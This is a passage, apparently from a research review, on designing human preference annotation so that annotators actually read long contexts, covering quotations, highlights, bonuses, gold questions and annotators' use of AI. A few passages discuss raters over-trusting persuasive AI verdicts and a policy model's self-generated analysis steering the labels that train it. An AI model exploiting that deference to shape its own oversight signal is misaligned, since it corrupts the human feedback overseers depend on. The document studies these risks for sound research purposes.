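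The checklist comes from Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, in which agreement rose slightly but not significantly. Splitting responses into claims changes how annotators read the responses, but not how they read the context. None of these experiments had preference annotators consult a long attachment, so the evidence for designs that do so comes from related tasks.

### Questions about the text before the rating

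In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) paid crowd workers five cents to rate the quality of a Wikipedia article. In the first experiment, workers also had to suggest improvements, and many wrote "None" or pasted the same suggestion for every article. In the second experiment, workers had to count the article's references, images and sections and give four to six keywords summarizing it before they rated it.

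| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment, with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid written answers | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Ratings finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time per rating | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with ratings by Wikipedia administrators | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The questions probably helped, but the comparison is weak. The researchers ran the experiments one after the other and didn't assign workers at random. Eight workers had produced 73% of the suspect responses in the first experiment, so the results could have improved simply because a few people stayed away. Workers also had different writing tasks, suggesting improvements in one experiment and giving keywords in the other. With only 14 articles, the rise in the correlation could easily be due to chance.

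Workers spent some of the extra two and a half minutes counting images, which helps little in judging an article's quality. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, object that workers can answer such side questions without doing the real task. Kittur and colleagues found the keyword question one of the most useful, because workers had to process the content to answer it. For the lease, asking about its rules on animals would be better than asking how many pages it has. But someone has to write that question and know the answer, which takes a lot of work if every item has a different attachment.

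The comprehension questions that de Langis and colleagues suggest for the later parts of responses remain untested. Such a question would probably get more annotators to read to the last paragraph, but it could also make whatever it asks about seem more important than it is. Because it asks about the response, it would not make annotators open a context document such as a lease.

### Quoting the evidence

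Annotators can point to the text that supports their judgment instead of answering a question the developer wrote. McDonnell and colleagues had crowd workers decide whether web pages were relevant to a search query. Workers only rated the page in one version of the task, while in the other they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. For each version, the researchers collected five judgments of each of 700 pages and compared them with existing expert judgments.

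| Design | Accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of five judges combined |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% | 86% |
| Rating with a quotation | 80% | 92% |

The researchers treated relevance as a yes-or-no question when they calculated these figures and ignored the quotations themselves, so the improvement came entirely from asking for quotations. Workers may have read more closely to find a quotation. The extra work may also have put off people who wanted to click through quickly, since workers on Mechanical Turk choose their tasks.

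Workers who completed at least 20 tasks took only slightly longer with a quotation, averaging 29 seconds compared with 27 without. They made up only about 8% of the workforce but supplied about half of the judgments. Newcomers needed longer to get used to the quotation task. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues later used the design to collect roughly 25,000 judgments for *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018).

Other people can also check a quotation. McDonnell and colleagues showed one worker's rating and quotation to further workers, who could confirm or change the rating. Accuracy was 85% with one reviewer and 96% with four, compared with 92% for five people who judged independently. The paper also reports that reviewers corrected 82% of the first judge's errors and introduced none. Those figures imply 96% accuracy, so they seem to describe the four reviewers together.

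The quotations were also used to filter out judgments whose quoted text didn't overlap with another annotator's. This raised the accuracy of five annotators' combined judgments from 92% to 96%. The filter works when careful annotators tend to find the same passage. It would fail on the lease if four annotators quoted the pet clause on page 19 and a fifth quoted the addendum on page 27, because it would discard the judgment of the only annotator who had found the exception.

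For preference labels, a quotation from the context is better evidence of reading than a general explanation. Participants in Wu's experiment wrote fluent reasons for choices they hadn't made, but a program can check whether a quoted sentence appears in the context. A genuine quotation still doesn't show that the annotator used it to judge, because someone can choose a polished answer first and then look for a sentence that seems to support it. Some judgments also have no sentence to quote. In about 10% of cases, McDonnell and colleagues' workers typed a fixed phrase instead, because the page's text didn't support their judgment. An annotator checking that a lease *doesn't* mention parking would have to do the same.

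It also matters which text annotators have to mark. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) has them highlight what they like and dislike in two responses before choosing one. The instructions are to "briefly skim" the document both responses are based on. This directs close attention to the responses, where annotators can judge phrasing, but not to the document, which they would need to spot factual errors.

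### Highlighted passages

A developer can also mark the important passages for the annotator. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* with workers who sorted research abstracts and product reviews. For example, workers judged whether a paper described technology for online social interaction. The researchers varied the share of documents with useful highlights from none to all, and gave another group plain text.

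Good highlights cut the median time per abstract from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, or by 44%, when each page contained six long abstracts. But workers were not significantly more accurate with any version of the highlights than with plain text. They seem to have used the highlights to finish sooner, as the stopping rule predicts, since a highlight lowers the expected gain from reading the rest.

Wrong highlights harmed workers' performance more. The table shows F1 scores for the question about technology. F1 combines the share of relevant papers that workers found with the share of the papers they selected that were relevant, and a perfect score is 1. Workers with plain text scored 0.717.

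| Share of documents with useful highlights | F1 where highlights were good | F1 where highlights were misleading |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.333 |
| 33% | 0.731 | 0.178 |
| 66% | 0.725 | 0.551 |
| All | 0.744 | – |

Good highlights raised the score by at most 0.027, while misleading ones lowered it by between 0.17 and 0.54. The scores for misleading highlights are less certain because they come from subsets of the documents, but the difference is large. Workers whose highlights were all useless decided faster than workers whose highlights were useful a third of the time. Ramírez and colleagues think the first group learned to ignore their highlights. This may be harder to do when highlights are sometimes right.

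Highlights can also affect which workers do the task. In the test with six abstracts per page, 41% of workers who saw highlights went through with the task, compared with 23% of those who saw plain text. The plain-text group may therefore have been more committed, which would make the comparison understate the benefit of highlighting.

When programs chose the highlights, only 18% to 62% were useful, depending on the program and the question. One program, a question-answering model, highlighted a passage even when the document contained nothing relevant. Current models would do much better, but a correct highlight can still mislead annotators. If a program marks the pet clause on page 19 but not the addendum's exception for small dogs, annotators who rely on the highlight will get the answer wrong when the dog is small enough to qualify.

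### Judging small units

Annotators may find it easier to check a long response one statement at a time. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, tested this with summaries of short stories and biomedical papers. The source texts averaged about 5,000 and 3,000 words. Annotators either rated the whole summary for faithfulness or judged each clause separately, marking whether the source supported it. The summary's score was then

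faithfulness = supported clauses / all clauses

When summaries were scored by averaging many yes-or-no answers instead of by a single overall rating, annotators' scores for the same summary varied less. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for biomedical papers. This may not mean that annotators read more carefully, because people use rating scales differently and an average of many yes-or-no answers varies less than a single rating. For the stories, the overall ratings also came from an earlier project with different annotators. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

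The score counts every statement equally, which is a problem when one fact decides which answer is right. Suppose the polished "yes" about the dog makes ten statements, and nine of them, about deposits and cleaning, are true. It scores 90%. The clumsy "no" makes four statements, one of which gets a page number wrong, and scores 75%. Even if an annotator checked every statement correctly, the score would favor the wrong answer.

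Krishna and colleagues also found that annotators could judge a random half of the clauses and still rank summaries much as before, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores. This is a useful way to reduce annotators' work when errors are common. For the lease, however, an annotator would have a 50% chance of not being shown the one statement that matters.

The researchers then linked each clause to sentences in the source. They gave annotators 50 summaries with a planted error and 50 without, and highlighted source sentences chosen by either a program or the researchers.

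| Highlights in the source | Accuracy | Median time per clause | Median time, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41.4 s | 115.6 s |
| Chosen by a program | 92% | 48.2 s | 84.6 s |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 40.4 s | 60.4 s |

Highlights saved time only on the first few clauses of a summary. Annotators judged many clauses from the same summary, and by the later ones they knew the source well enough not to need the highlights. Preference annotators often judge a single pair of responses per document, so their work resembles judging those first few clauses. Good highlights might therefore save them more time than highlights saved overall in this test.

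Three of the five annotators who answered a questionnaire said that the highlights alone would not have been enough, and the other two said they were sometimes enough for the stories. One had started by skimming but decided it was easier to read the entire document first. Most also searched for keywords, especially when a clause seemed wrong, because they had to look through the whole source before they could say that nothing supported it.

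*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to preference annotation. Its interface uses a language model to split both responses into short claims. It fades claims that seem less relevant to the conversation and draws lines between similar claims in the two responses. The original text stays available. In an experiment, 160 people each judged five pairs with this interface and five with an ordinary one.

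Participants' choices matched the labels in Anthropic's dataset 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one, and they took 18 seconds longer per choice with the new interface. The difference was statistically significant, but the experiment used only ten pairs of responses, so it might not hold for other pairs. The labels are also a weak standard for judging accuracy, since each is a single crowdworker's choice. The new interface may have helped participants notice what that crowdworker noticed, whether or not it made the response better.

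One participant warned that people using the interface might not read the text as a whole. Shi and colleagues agree that the interface is less suitable for judging tone, style or coherence. It could also fade a decisive detail that the program rated as irrelevant. For example, if the response is about keeping a dog, the program might rate a remark about an addendum as irrelevant.

### Changing the order or dividing the source

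In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers collected preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers first wrote down how they understood each summary without seeing the post, then read the post and compared the summaries. People who already know a story tend to fill in what a summary leaves unclear, so they may not notice that it would confuse other readers. The researchers found this step helpful for exposing ambiguity, but they didn't compare labels with and without it.

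Reading the response first can bias an annotator if the response is persuasive. After reading a confident "yes", an annotator may search a lease for permission and give less weight to a prohibition. Reading the lease first would protect against this, but the annotator might then overlook unclear wording in the answers. The better order probably depends on whether the developer worries more about ambiguity or errors.

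A text may also be so long that no order of presentation works. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI had a model summarize short sections of a book, then summarize groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people can compare two summaries against a source of manageable length. Under the guidelines, a summary should leave out nothing more important than what it includes.

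Annotators at the upper levels can apply this rule only to what the lower-level summaries contain. If a chapter summary leaves out a minor character who turns out to be the murderer, someone comparing summaries of the whole book cannot notice the omission from the summaries alone. Labelers who worked from lower-level summaries written by other people could give feedback on those summaries. This would help with visible problems, such as contradictions, but not with a missing detail that the summaries gave no sign of.

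Dividing a lease into sections works poorly for the same reason. The pet clause and the addendum containing its exception would fall into different sections. An annotator who saw only pages 15 to 20 would correctly approve a summary that says the lease forbids dogs, and anyone combining the summaries would learn of the exception only if another summary included it.

### Help from AI

An AI assistant can search a long text for evidence much faster than an annotator can, but people may accept its conclusion without checking the evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

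*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of help have this effect. Raters judged whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker and focused on 280 sentences for which its confidence was low. It judged 60.5% of these correctly, while people working alone judged 69.3% correctly. Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, then rated such sentences with different kinds of help or none.

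Overall accuracy rose significantly only when raters saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. These raters were right 73.3% of the time. Comparing the sentences the AI judged correctly with those it judged incorrectly shows why.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
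| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

The full explanation helped most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Since the AI was right about 60.5% of the sentences, the overall effect is roughly

change in accuracy = 0.605 × gain when the AI is right − 0.395 × loss when it is wrong

If the AI is right about 60.5% of the time, a loss of about 22.5 percentage points in rater accuracy when it is wrong cancels a gain of 14.7 points when it is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same gain outweighs any possible loss, because cancelling it would take a loss of about 132 points. Showing raters the AI's verdicts can therefore raise their average accuracy when the AI is reliable. But they would still do worse on the items it gets wrong, which are the items where a developer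 most needs an independent human judgment.

Raters still relied too much on the AI even though the interface warned them in several places that the information could mislead them. Showing two opposing AI arguments removed the over-reliance but didn't raise accuracy. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the arguments. They also report that, in earlier research, debates between AIs helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. An annotator who hasn't read the lease is in the judge's position, but Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how badly a one-sided argument can mislead such a person.

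The benefit of quotations also disappeared as raters gained experience. Between the first and last rounds, the accuracy of raters working alone rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences. In the last round, quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate. Testing an assistant on new annotators may therefore mislead developers about how it will affect the same people a few months later.

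The researchers got their best result by using the AI's judgments on sentences where its confidence was high and sending the rest to people. This approach was 89.3% accurate when the people worked without help and 91.3% when they saw quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Part of the difference between 89.3% and 91.3% probably came from practice, because the people who saw quotations took part later. In the final round, the combination reached 90.3% without quotations.

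Fact-checking has right answers, so a rater can test the AI's verdict against a quotation, but preferences often can't be checked this way, which may make AI suggestions harder to resist. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowd workers labeled text in subjective tasks, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made workers more confident but no faster, and their labels became more like the model's. When the researchers used these labels as the answer key for evaluating models, F1 scores for some labels rose by as much as 0.56.

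The same thing could happen in preference annotation if an AI recommended one of the two responses. The labels would partly reflect the AI's preferences, and a reward model trained on them would learn those preferences as if they were human. If the AI favored long answers, its recommendations would strengthen a bias that many annotators already have.

The evidence on critiques is mixed, though they seem safer because they point to a specific flaw that the annotator can check. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of AI output. The model outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

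In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), crowd workers who saw AI summaries of the evidence judged claims about as accurately as those who saw the full evidence, and took much less time. The researchers caution that a summary can omit a nuance that matters in a complex case. For example, an annotator who sees a summary of the lease that leaves out the addendum has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

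Some developers already show such material to preference annotators. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators see the user's query and the candidate responses next to retrieved reference notes and an analysis of what the user wanted. They score each response separately for qualities such as factual grounding, then compare the responses. The notes could help in the same way as quotations. The analysis is riskier because the policy model, the model being trained, generates it. If the analysis is wrong about what the user wanted, annotators may accept the error and reward responses that share it.

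### The lease under two layouts

These results suggest laying out the lease question so that annotators find the evidence before they see the answers. Suppose the clause on page 19 reads "The tenant may not keep domestic animals." Answer A is the polished "yes" and answer B is the clumsy "no".

| Step | Plain side-by-side layout | Layout that starts with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question, both answers and a link to the lease appear together | The question and the lease appear with a search box, and the answers stay hidden |
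| 2 | The annotator may open the lease | The annotator selects the passage that settles the question, or marks that there is none |
| 3 | – | The annotator writes what the passage means for the user |
| 4 | The annotator chooses A or B | The answers appear beside the passage, and the annotator chooses A or B or marks that both get it wrong |

In the plain layout, an annotator can choose answer A within 30 seconds without opening the lease, and the developer learns only that they chose A. In the other layout, the annotator has to search the lease before answer A's polished writing can influence them. The search might take a couple of minutes.

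The extra steps would also help the developer see whether an annotator failed to find, understand or use the clause, since the plain layout produces the same label in all three cases. For example, an annotator who selects page 19 but writes that the clause covers only farm animals has found it but misunderstood it.

Selecting a clause first would help little with requests that depend on the whole document, such as a summary. It could also narrow attention too much, because an annotator who sees the pet clause next to the answers might check only what they say about dogs and miss an invented rule about the deposit.

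The most serious problem is that annotators can stop searching too soon. Suppose the user has a seven-kilogram terrier, which the addendum on page 27 allows, so answer A is right. Annotators using the plain layout may choose A just because it looks better. Those using the other layout will probably search for "animal", select page 19 and choose answer B. Although they followed the interface's instructions, their labels will be wrong more often than those of people who never opened the lease.

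After annotators select a passage, a developer could ask them to look for anything elsewhere in the lease that changes the clause. The developer could also adapt McDonnell and colleagues' review stage by showing a second annotator the selected passage and asking them to find another that contradicts it. The second annotator would need the full lease, since the addendum isn't in the selected passage.

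## Tests of pay, bonuses and attention checks

Searching a lease for a clause and then for its exceptions takes time. Annotators who earn a fixed amount per item lose money by doing it. Suppose a developer pays $0.20 for each story an annotator rates:

hourly income = $0.20 × 3,600 / seconds per story

| Seconds per story | Hourly income |
|---|---|
| 13 | $55 |
| 40 | $18 |
| 70 | $10 |

A fast worker in Karpinska and colleagues' study spent a median of 13 seconds per story. The researchers' cut-off was 40 seconds, and the English teachers averaged about 70 on stories written by people. At the same pay per story, someone working at the teachers' pace would earn less than a fifth as much per hour as the fast worker. Admitting only workers with high approval rates did little to keep out the fast ones.

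### Paying more and paying for quality

Mason and Watts found in 2009 that higher pay led Mechanical Turk workers to do more tasks, but not to do them better. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they may have felt no better rewarded than the others. A quota system produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues had 1,000 workers look for 20 spelling errors planted in an article of 500 to 700 words. The errors were spread through the text, so workers had to read closely to find most of them. Everyone received $0.50, and some could earn more.

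| Additional payment | Errors found, compared with no additional payment | Average total pay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | $1.50 |
| $1 for finding 75% of the errors that other workers found | 1.3 more | $0.97 |

Both offers improved the work, but the bonus cost a third less. Workers also seem to have worried about rejection. When the researchers promised to pay the $0.50 to anyone who found a single error, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors. Ho and colleagues suggest that higher pay makes people work harder when they are unsure how good their work must be to get paid. In earlier experiments, easy tasks or clear instructions may have removed that uncertainty. Preference annotators may have little reason to worry about rejection, because a developer can rarely prove that a single choice was careless.

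In further experiments, a five-cent bonus had little effect, while each additional dollar was associated with 1.4 more errors found. Workers did better when asked to match 75% of what others had found, and probably also when asked to match 25%. A target of 100% brought no significant improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

### Tasks where more effort helps

The same $1 bonus did not significantly improve transcriptions of handwriting or accented speech. Workers already transcribed 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75.4% of the spoken words right, but those who spent longer did no better, whereas proofreaders found 0.42 more errors for each additional minute they spent. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses help when a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that people can do it better by trying harder. They recommend a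 small trial with fixed pay to see whether workers who take longer produce better work.

Bonuses would help more with some preference items than with others. Pang and colleagues' readers answered far more questions correctly when they had time to read the whole text, so a bonus could plausibly improve judgments that depend on a long attachment. It would help less with a choice between two equally good birthday poems. A trial that mixed both kinds of item could show a weak average effect and lead a developer to drop bonuses that would have helped with the attachments.

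Such a trial also needs items with known answers. Slower annotators may differ from faster ones in ability or conscientiousness, so assigning time limits at random would give a clearer result.

### Bonuses for agreeing with others

When a developer doesn't know the right answers, it can pay annotators for agreeing with each other. Shaw and colleagues (2011) tested fourteen incentive schemes on people analyzing web content. Of the four schemes that tied pay to performance, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers made a significant difference, according to Ho and colleagues. The bonuses were just three cents on a base of 30 cents, which may explain why the others had no significant effect.

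Rewarding agreement can backfire if most annotators share a shortcut. In the ibuprofen example, the shorter response is right. Suppose careful readers choose it 85% of the time and skimmers, who favor longer responses, choose it 10% of the time. Suppose also that the developer pays a bonus whenever an annotator agrees with a randomly chosen colleague.

| Share of colleagues who read carefully | Careful reader's chance of the bonus | Skimmer's chance of the bonus |
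|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.5% | 22% |
| 30% | 38% | 64% |

With the bonus, annotators earn more by reading this item carefully only if more than about 53% of their colleagues do too. Below that share, skimming earns more, and each annotator who switches to skimming makes it more profitable for the rest.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that removes the advantage annotators gain when they agree by using the same shortcut. The score was designed for annotators who copy answers from AI, but a developer could adapt it for those who choose the longer response. An annotator gains a point for agreeing with a colleague on the same item, and loses a point if that answer matches the colleague's answer to a different item. The developer compares only items on which the shortcut gives the same answer.

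For length, the developer would record each choice as "longer" or "shorter". Suppose the longer response is right on 80% of items. Two careful readers give the same answer 74.5% of the time on the same item and 58.8% of the time on different items, so they average the difference, 0.157 points. A skimmer who picks the longer response 90% of the time, whatever the item, matches a colleague as often on different items as on the same item and averages zero. Even if only 30% of colleagues read carefully, a careful reader still averages 0.047 points, though the developer would need many items per annotator to detect such a small lead.

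The method also requires the developer to know which shortcut skimmers use. If skimmers favored a confident tone as well as length, they could still earn points for agreeing about tone. Zhang and colleagues tested their version on real labels with simulated cheaters. They found it feasible to detect people who copy an AI or guess on some items, but harder to detect people who form their own judgment and then selectively replace it with the AI's.

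A simpler option is to compare annotators' judgments with those of someone who has read the context. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI screened applicants for its InstructGPT project partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a "soft" cut-off of 75%. This method depends on how carefully the researchers read. If they skipped an attachment, the screening would favor applicants who made the same mistake.

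### Repeated items and incentive contracts

Checking annotators against experts can take a lot of expert time. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how many labels an expert must check to tell a committed annotator from one who guesses on some items. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, the estimate was about 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions, because many items were close enough that careful people disagree on them.

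They suggest showing annotators some items twice instead. If η is the share of items an annotator takes seriously, and δ is the chance that they end up guessing on such an item anyway, then

chance of giving the same answer twice = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.1, a fully committed annotator repeats their answer 95% of the time, and one who takes 80% of items seriously does so 86% of the time. But the model assumes that careless annotators choose at random. Repeated items can therefore expose random clicking, but they can miss a consistent shortcut. For example, someone who always picks the longer response would repeat every answer and look fully committed without reading the prompt.

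*How Humans Help LLMs* also compares an all-or-nothing bonus for passing such checks with linear pay, which rises with each item passed. The researchers measure how much worse off the developer is than if it could observe annotators' effort directly. With n checked items, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for linear pay. Ignoring constant factors, increasing the checked items from 20 to 2,000 would cut the loss about 16-fold with the bonus and 100-fold with linear pay.

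The bonus does worse because annotators adjust their effort to it. As the test becomes more precise, they can work just hard enough to be fairly sure of passing, which leaves some risk of failing by bad luck. These results are mathematical and assume that annotators weigh effort against expected pay. Workers in Ho and colleagues' study responded similarly to quite different pass marks, so real annotators may not adjust so finely.

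### Attention checks and gold questions

An attention check tests whether people are following the task at all, often by telling them which option to select. A gold question looks like an ordinary item, but the developer already knows the answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a study of 90 people on Prolific.

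Each participant chose the safer response in nine pairs. Two of these were checks, and participants who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 participants, the checks were ordinary pairs for which a reward model gave a very clear prediction. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an instruction to select a particular response.

| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed |
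|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Annotators who passed the gold questions were 11 percentage points more accurate than those who failed, compared with a gap of 7 points for the instructions. Each person judged only seven pairs, so even 11 points is less than one additional right answer per person, and the difference between the two methods could easily be chance. The researchers also suggest that gold questions influenced behavior more strongly, but the accuracy gap can't establish this because it may only reflect differences between annotators that existed before the test.

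Neither check required annotators to read much context. In one gold question, a user asks how to make an ex feel bad on social media. One response calls this "a nasty strategy" and the other gives tips, so an annotator can see which is safer without reading the prompt. The version with an instruction was a better test of reading, because the prompt ended with an instruction to choose the *harmful* response. Anyone who read only the responses would probably have failed. But reading to the end of a short prompt is weak evidence that an annotator would open a thirty-page lease. A comprehension question about the lease would test this better.

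### Gold questions that skimmers can pass

Suppose a developer gives each annotator 20 gold questions and requires 16 right answers. If an annotator is right with probability p on each question, then

chance of passing = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 16 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. A careful annotator who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.96, and a skimmer who is right 65% of the time passes with probability 0.12. The test separates them well.

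Attention checks can make careful reading pay if annotators earn a bonus for passing them. With a $50 bonus, a careful annotator expects to earn about $42 more than a skimmer. But if the batch has 100 items and careful reading takes three minutes longer per item, the careful annotator works five extra hours for that $42, so the bonus may still be too small.

Now suppose the longer response is the correct choice on every gold question, and the skimmer picks it 90% of the time. The skimmer is then right as often as the careful annotator and has the same 0.96 probability of passing, so the bonus no longer gives annotators a reason to read.

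To restore the test's power, some gold questions must have a shorter response that is right because of the context. If h is the share of such questions, and q is the probability that a skimmer picks the longer response, then

skimmer's accuracy = q(1 − h) + (1 − q)h

The table shows the results for q = 0.9. The careful annotator still has a 90% chance of getting each question right, so their chance of passing stays at 96%.

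| Gold questions where the shorter response is right | Skimmer's average accuracy | Skimmer's chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 90% | 96% |
| 2 of 20 | 82% | 77% |
| 5 of 20 | 70% | 11% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | Under 0.1% |

Five such questions are enough to stop most skimmers in this example. With ten, h is one half and the skimmer's accuracy is 50% for any q, so a habit of picking the shorter response doesn't help either. If the shorter response were right on all 20 questions, annotators could pass by learning to pick it.

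The same rule applies to formatting, fluency and a confident tone, but balancing each feature separately would take a lot of work. A developer can balance them all at once by using pairs of contexts, like the two versions of the lease, and showing each annotator one version at random. An annotator who reads only the responses would then be right half the time on average.

Liu and colleagues' way of choosing gold questions probably works against this rule. They pick the items where a reward model's predictions are most certain, and recommend using from a few tens to a hundred. On most of the six datasets they examined, the most certain tenth of predictions matched the existing labels over 90% of the time. But Mao and colleagues showed that much of a reward model's score can depend on the response alone, so its predictions will tend to be most certain when the response that fits the context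 also looks better. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the selected items. Those experts could also add items where the context favors the less polished response.

### Annotators who use AI

An annotator can also save time by giving the item to a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) used keystrokes and a program that detects AI-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers doing a summarization task had used a language model.

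More recent figures on suspected AI use depend heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use if participants copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something into every open question, or said they had used AI. They suspected 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

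Estimates for AI agents that complete whole surveys by themselves vary even more. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon and colleagues attributed fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses on 12 platforms to such agents, according to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026). Retraction Watch notes in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that two of the study's authors work for Prolific. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests for AI agents, depending on the platform. Only 2.4% of people tested in person failed. However, the higher figures may include many inattentive humans, because people working unsupervised at home may fail more often through carelessness.

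None of these studies measured AI use among preference annotators, whose labels are often single clicks with no text to examine. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine AI agents on a survey and found that written answers distinguished them from people better than timing or ratings did. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all, and newer models would probably pass more of the checks. Written answers are also becoming less reliable evidence. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) that existing text detectors did little better than chance when an agent imitated a particular person throughout a survey.

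Gold questions don't solve this problem, because an AI may answer them correctly. It could also read the whole lease in seconds and find the addendum that a human annotator missed. The label might then be more accurate than one from a person who skimmed, but it wouldn't be an independent human judgment.

Time cut-offs may not help either. The suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. Asking people not to use AI is easy and may help. None of the 50 Prolific participants who received this request showed signs of AI use, but only four had shown signs without the request. On another task, up to 24% of participants used AI despite such a request, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025).

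Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use to at least 27.5%, but it led some participants to take another shortcut, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

Xu and Malkin also tested whether participants had understood a paragraph about the study with a multiple-choice question. All the chatbots they tried answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of other participants. The researchers suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. A preference annotator who did the same would submit a fluent, AI-written justification for a choice made without reading.
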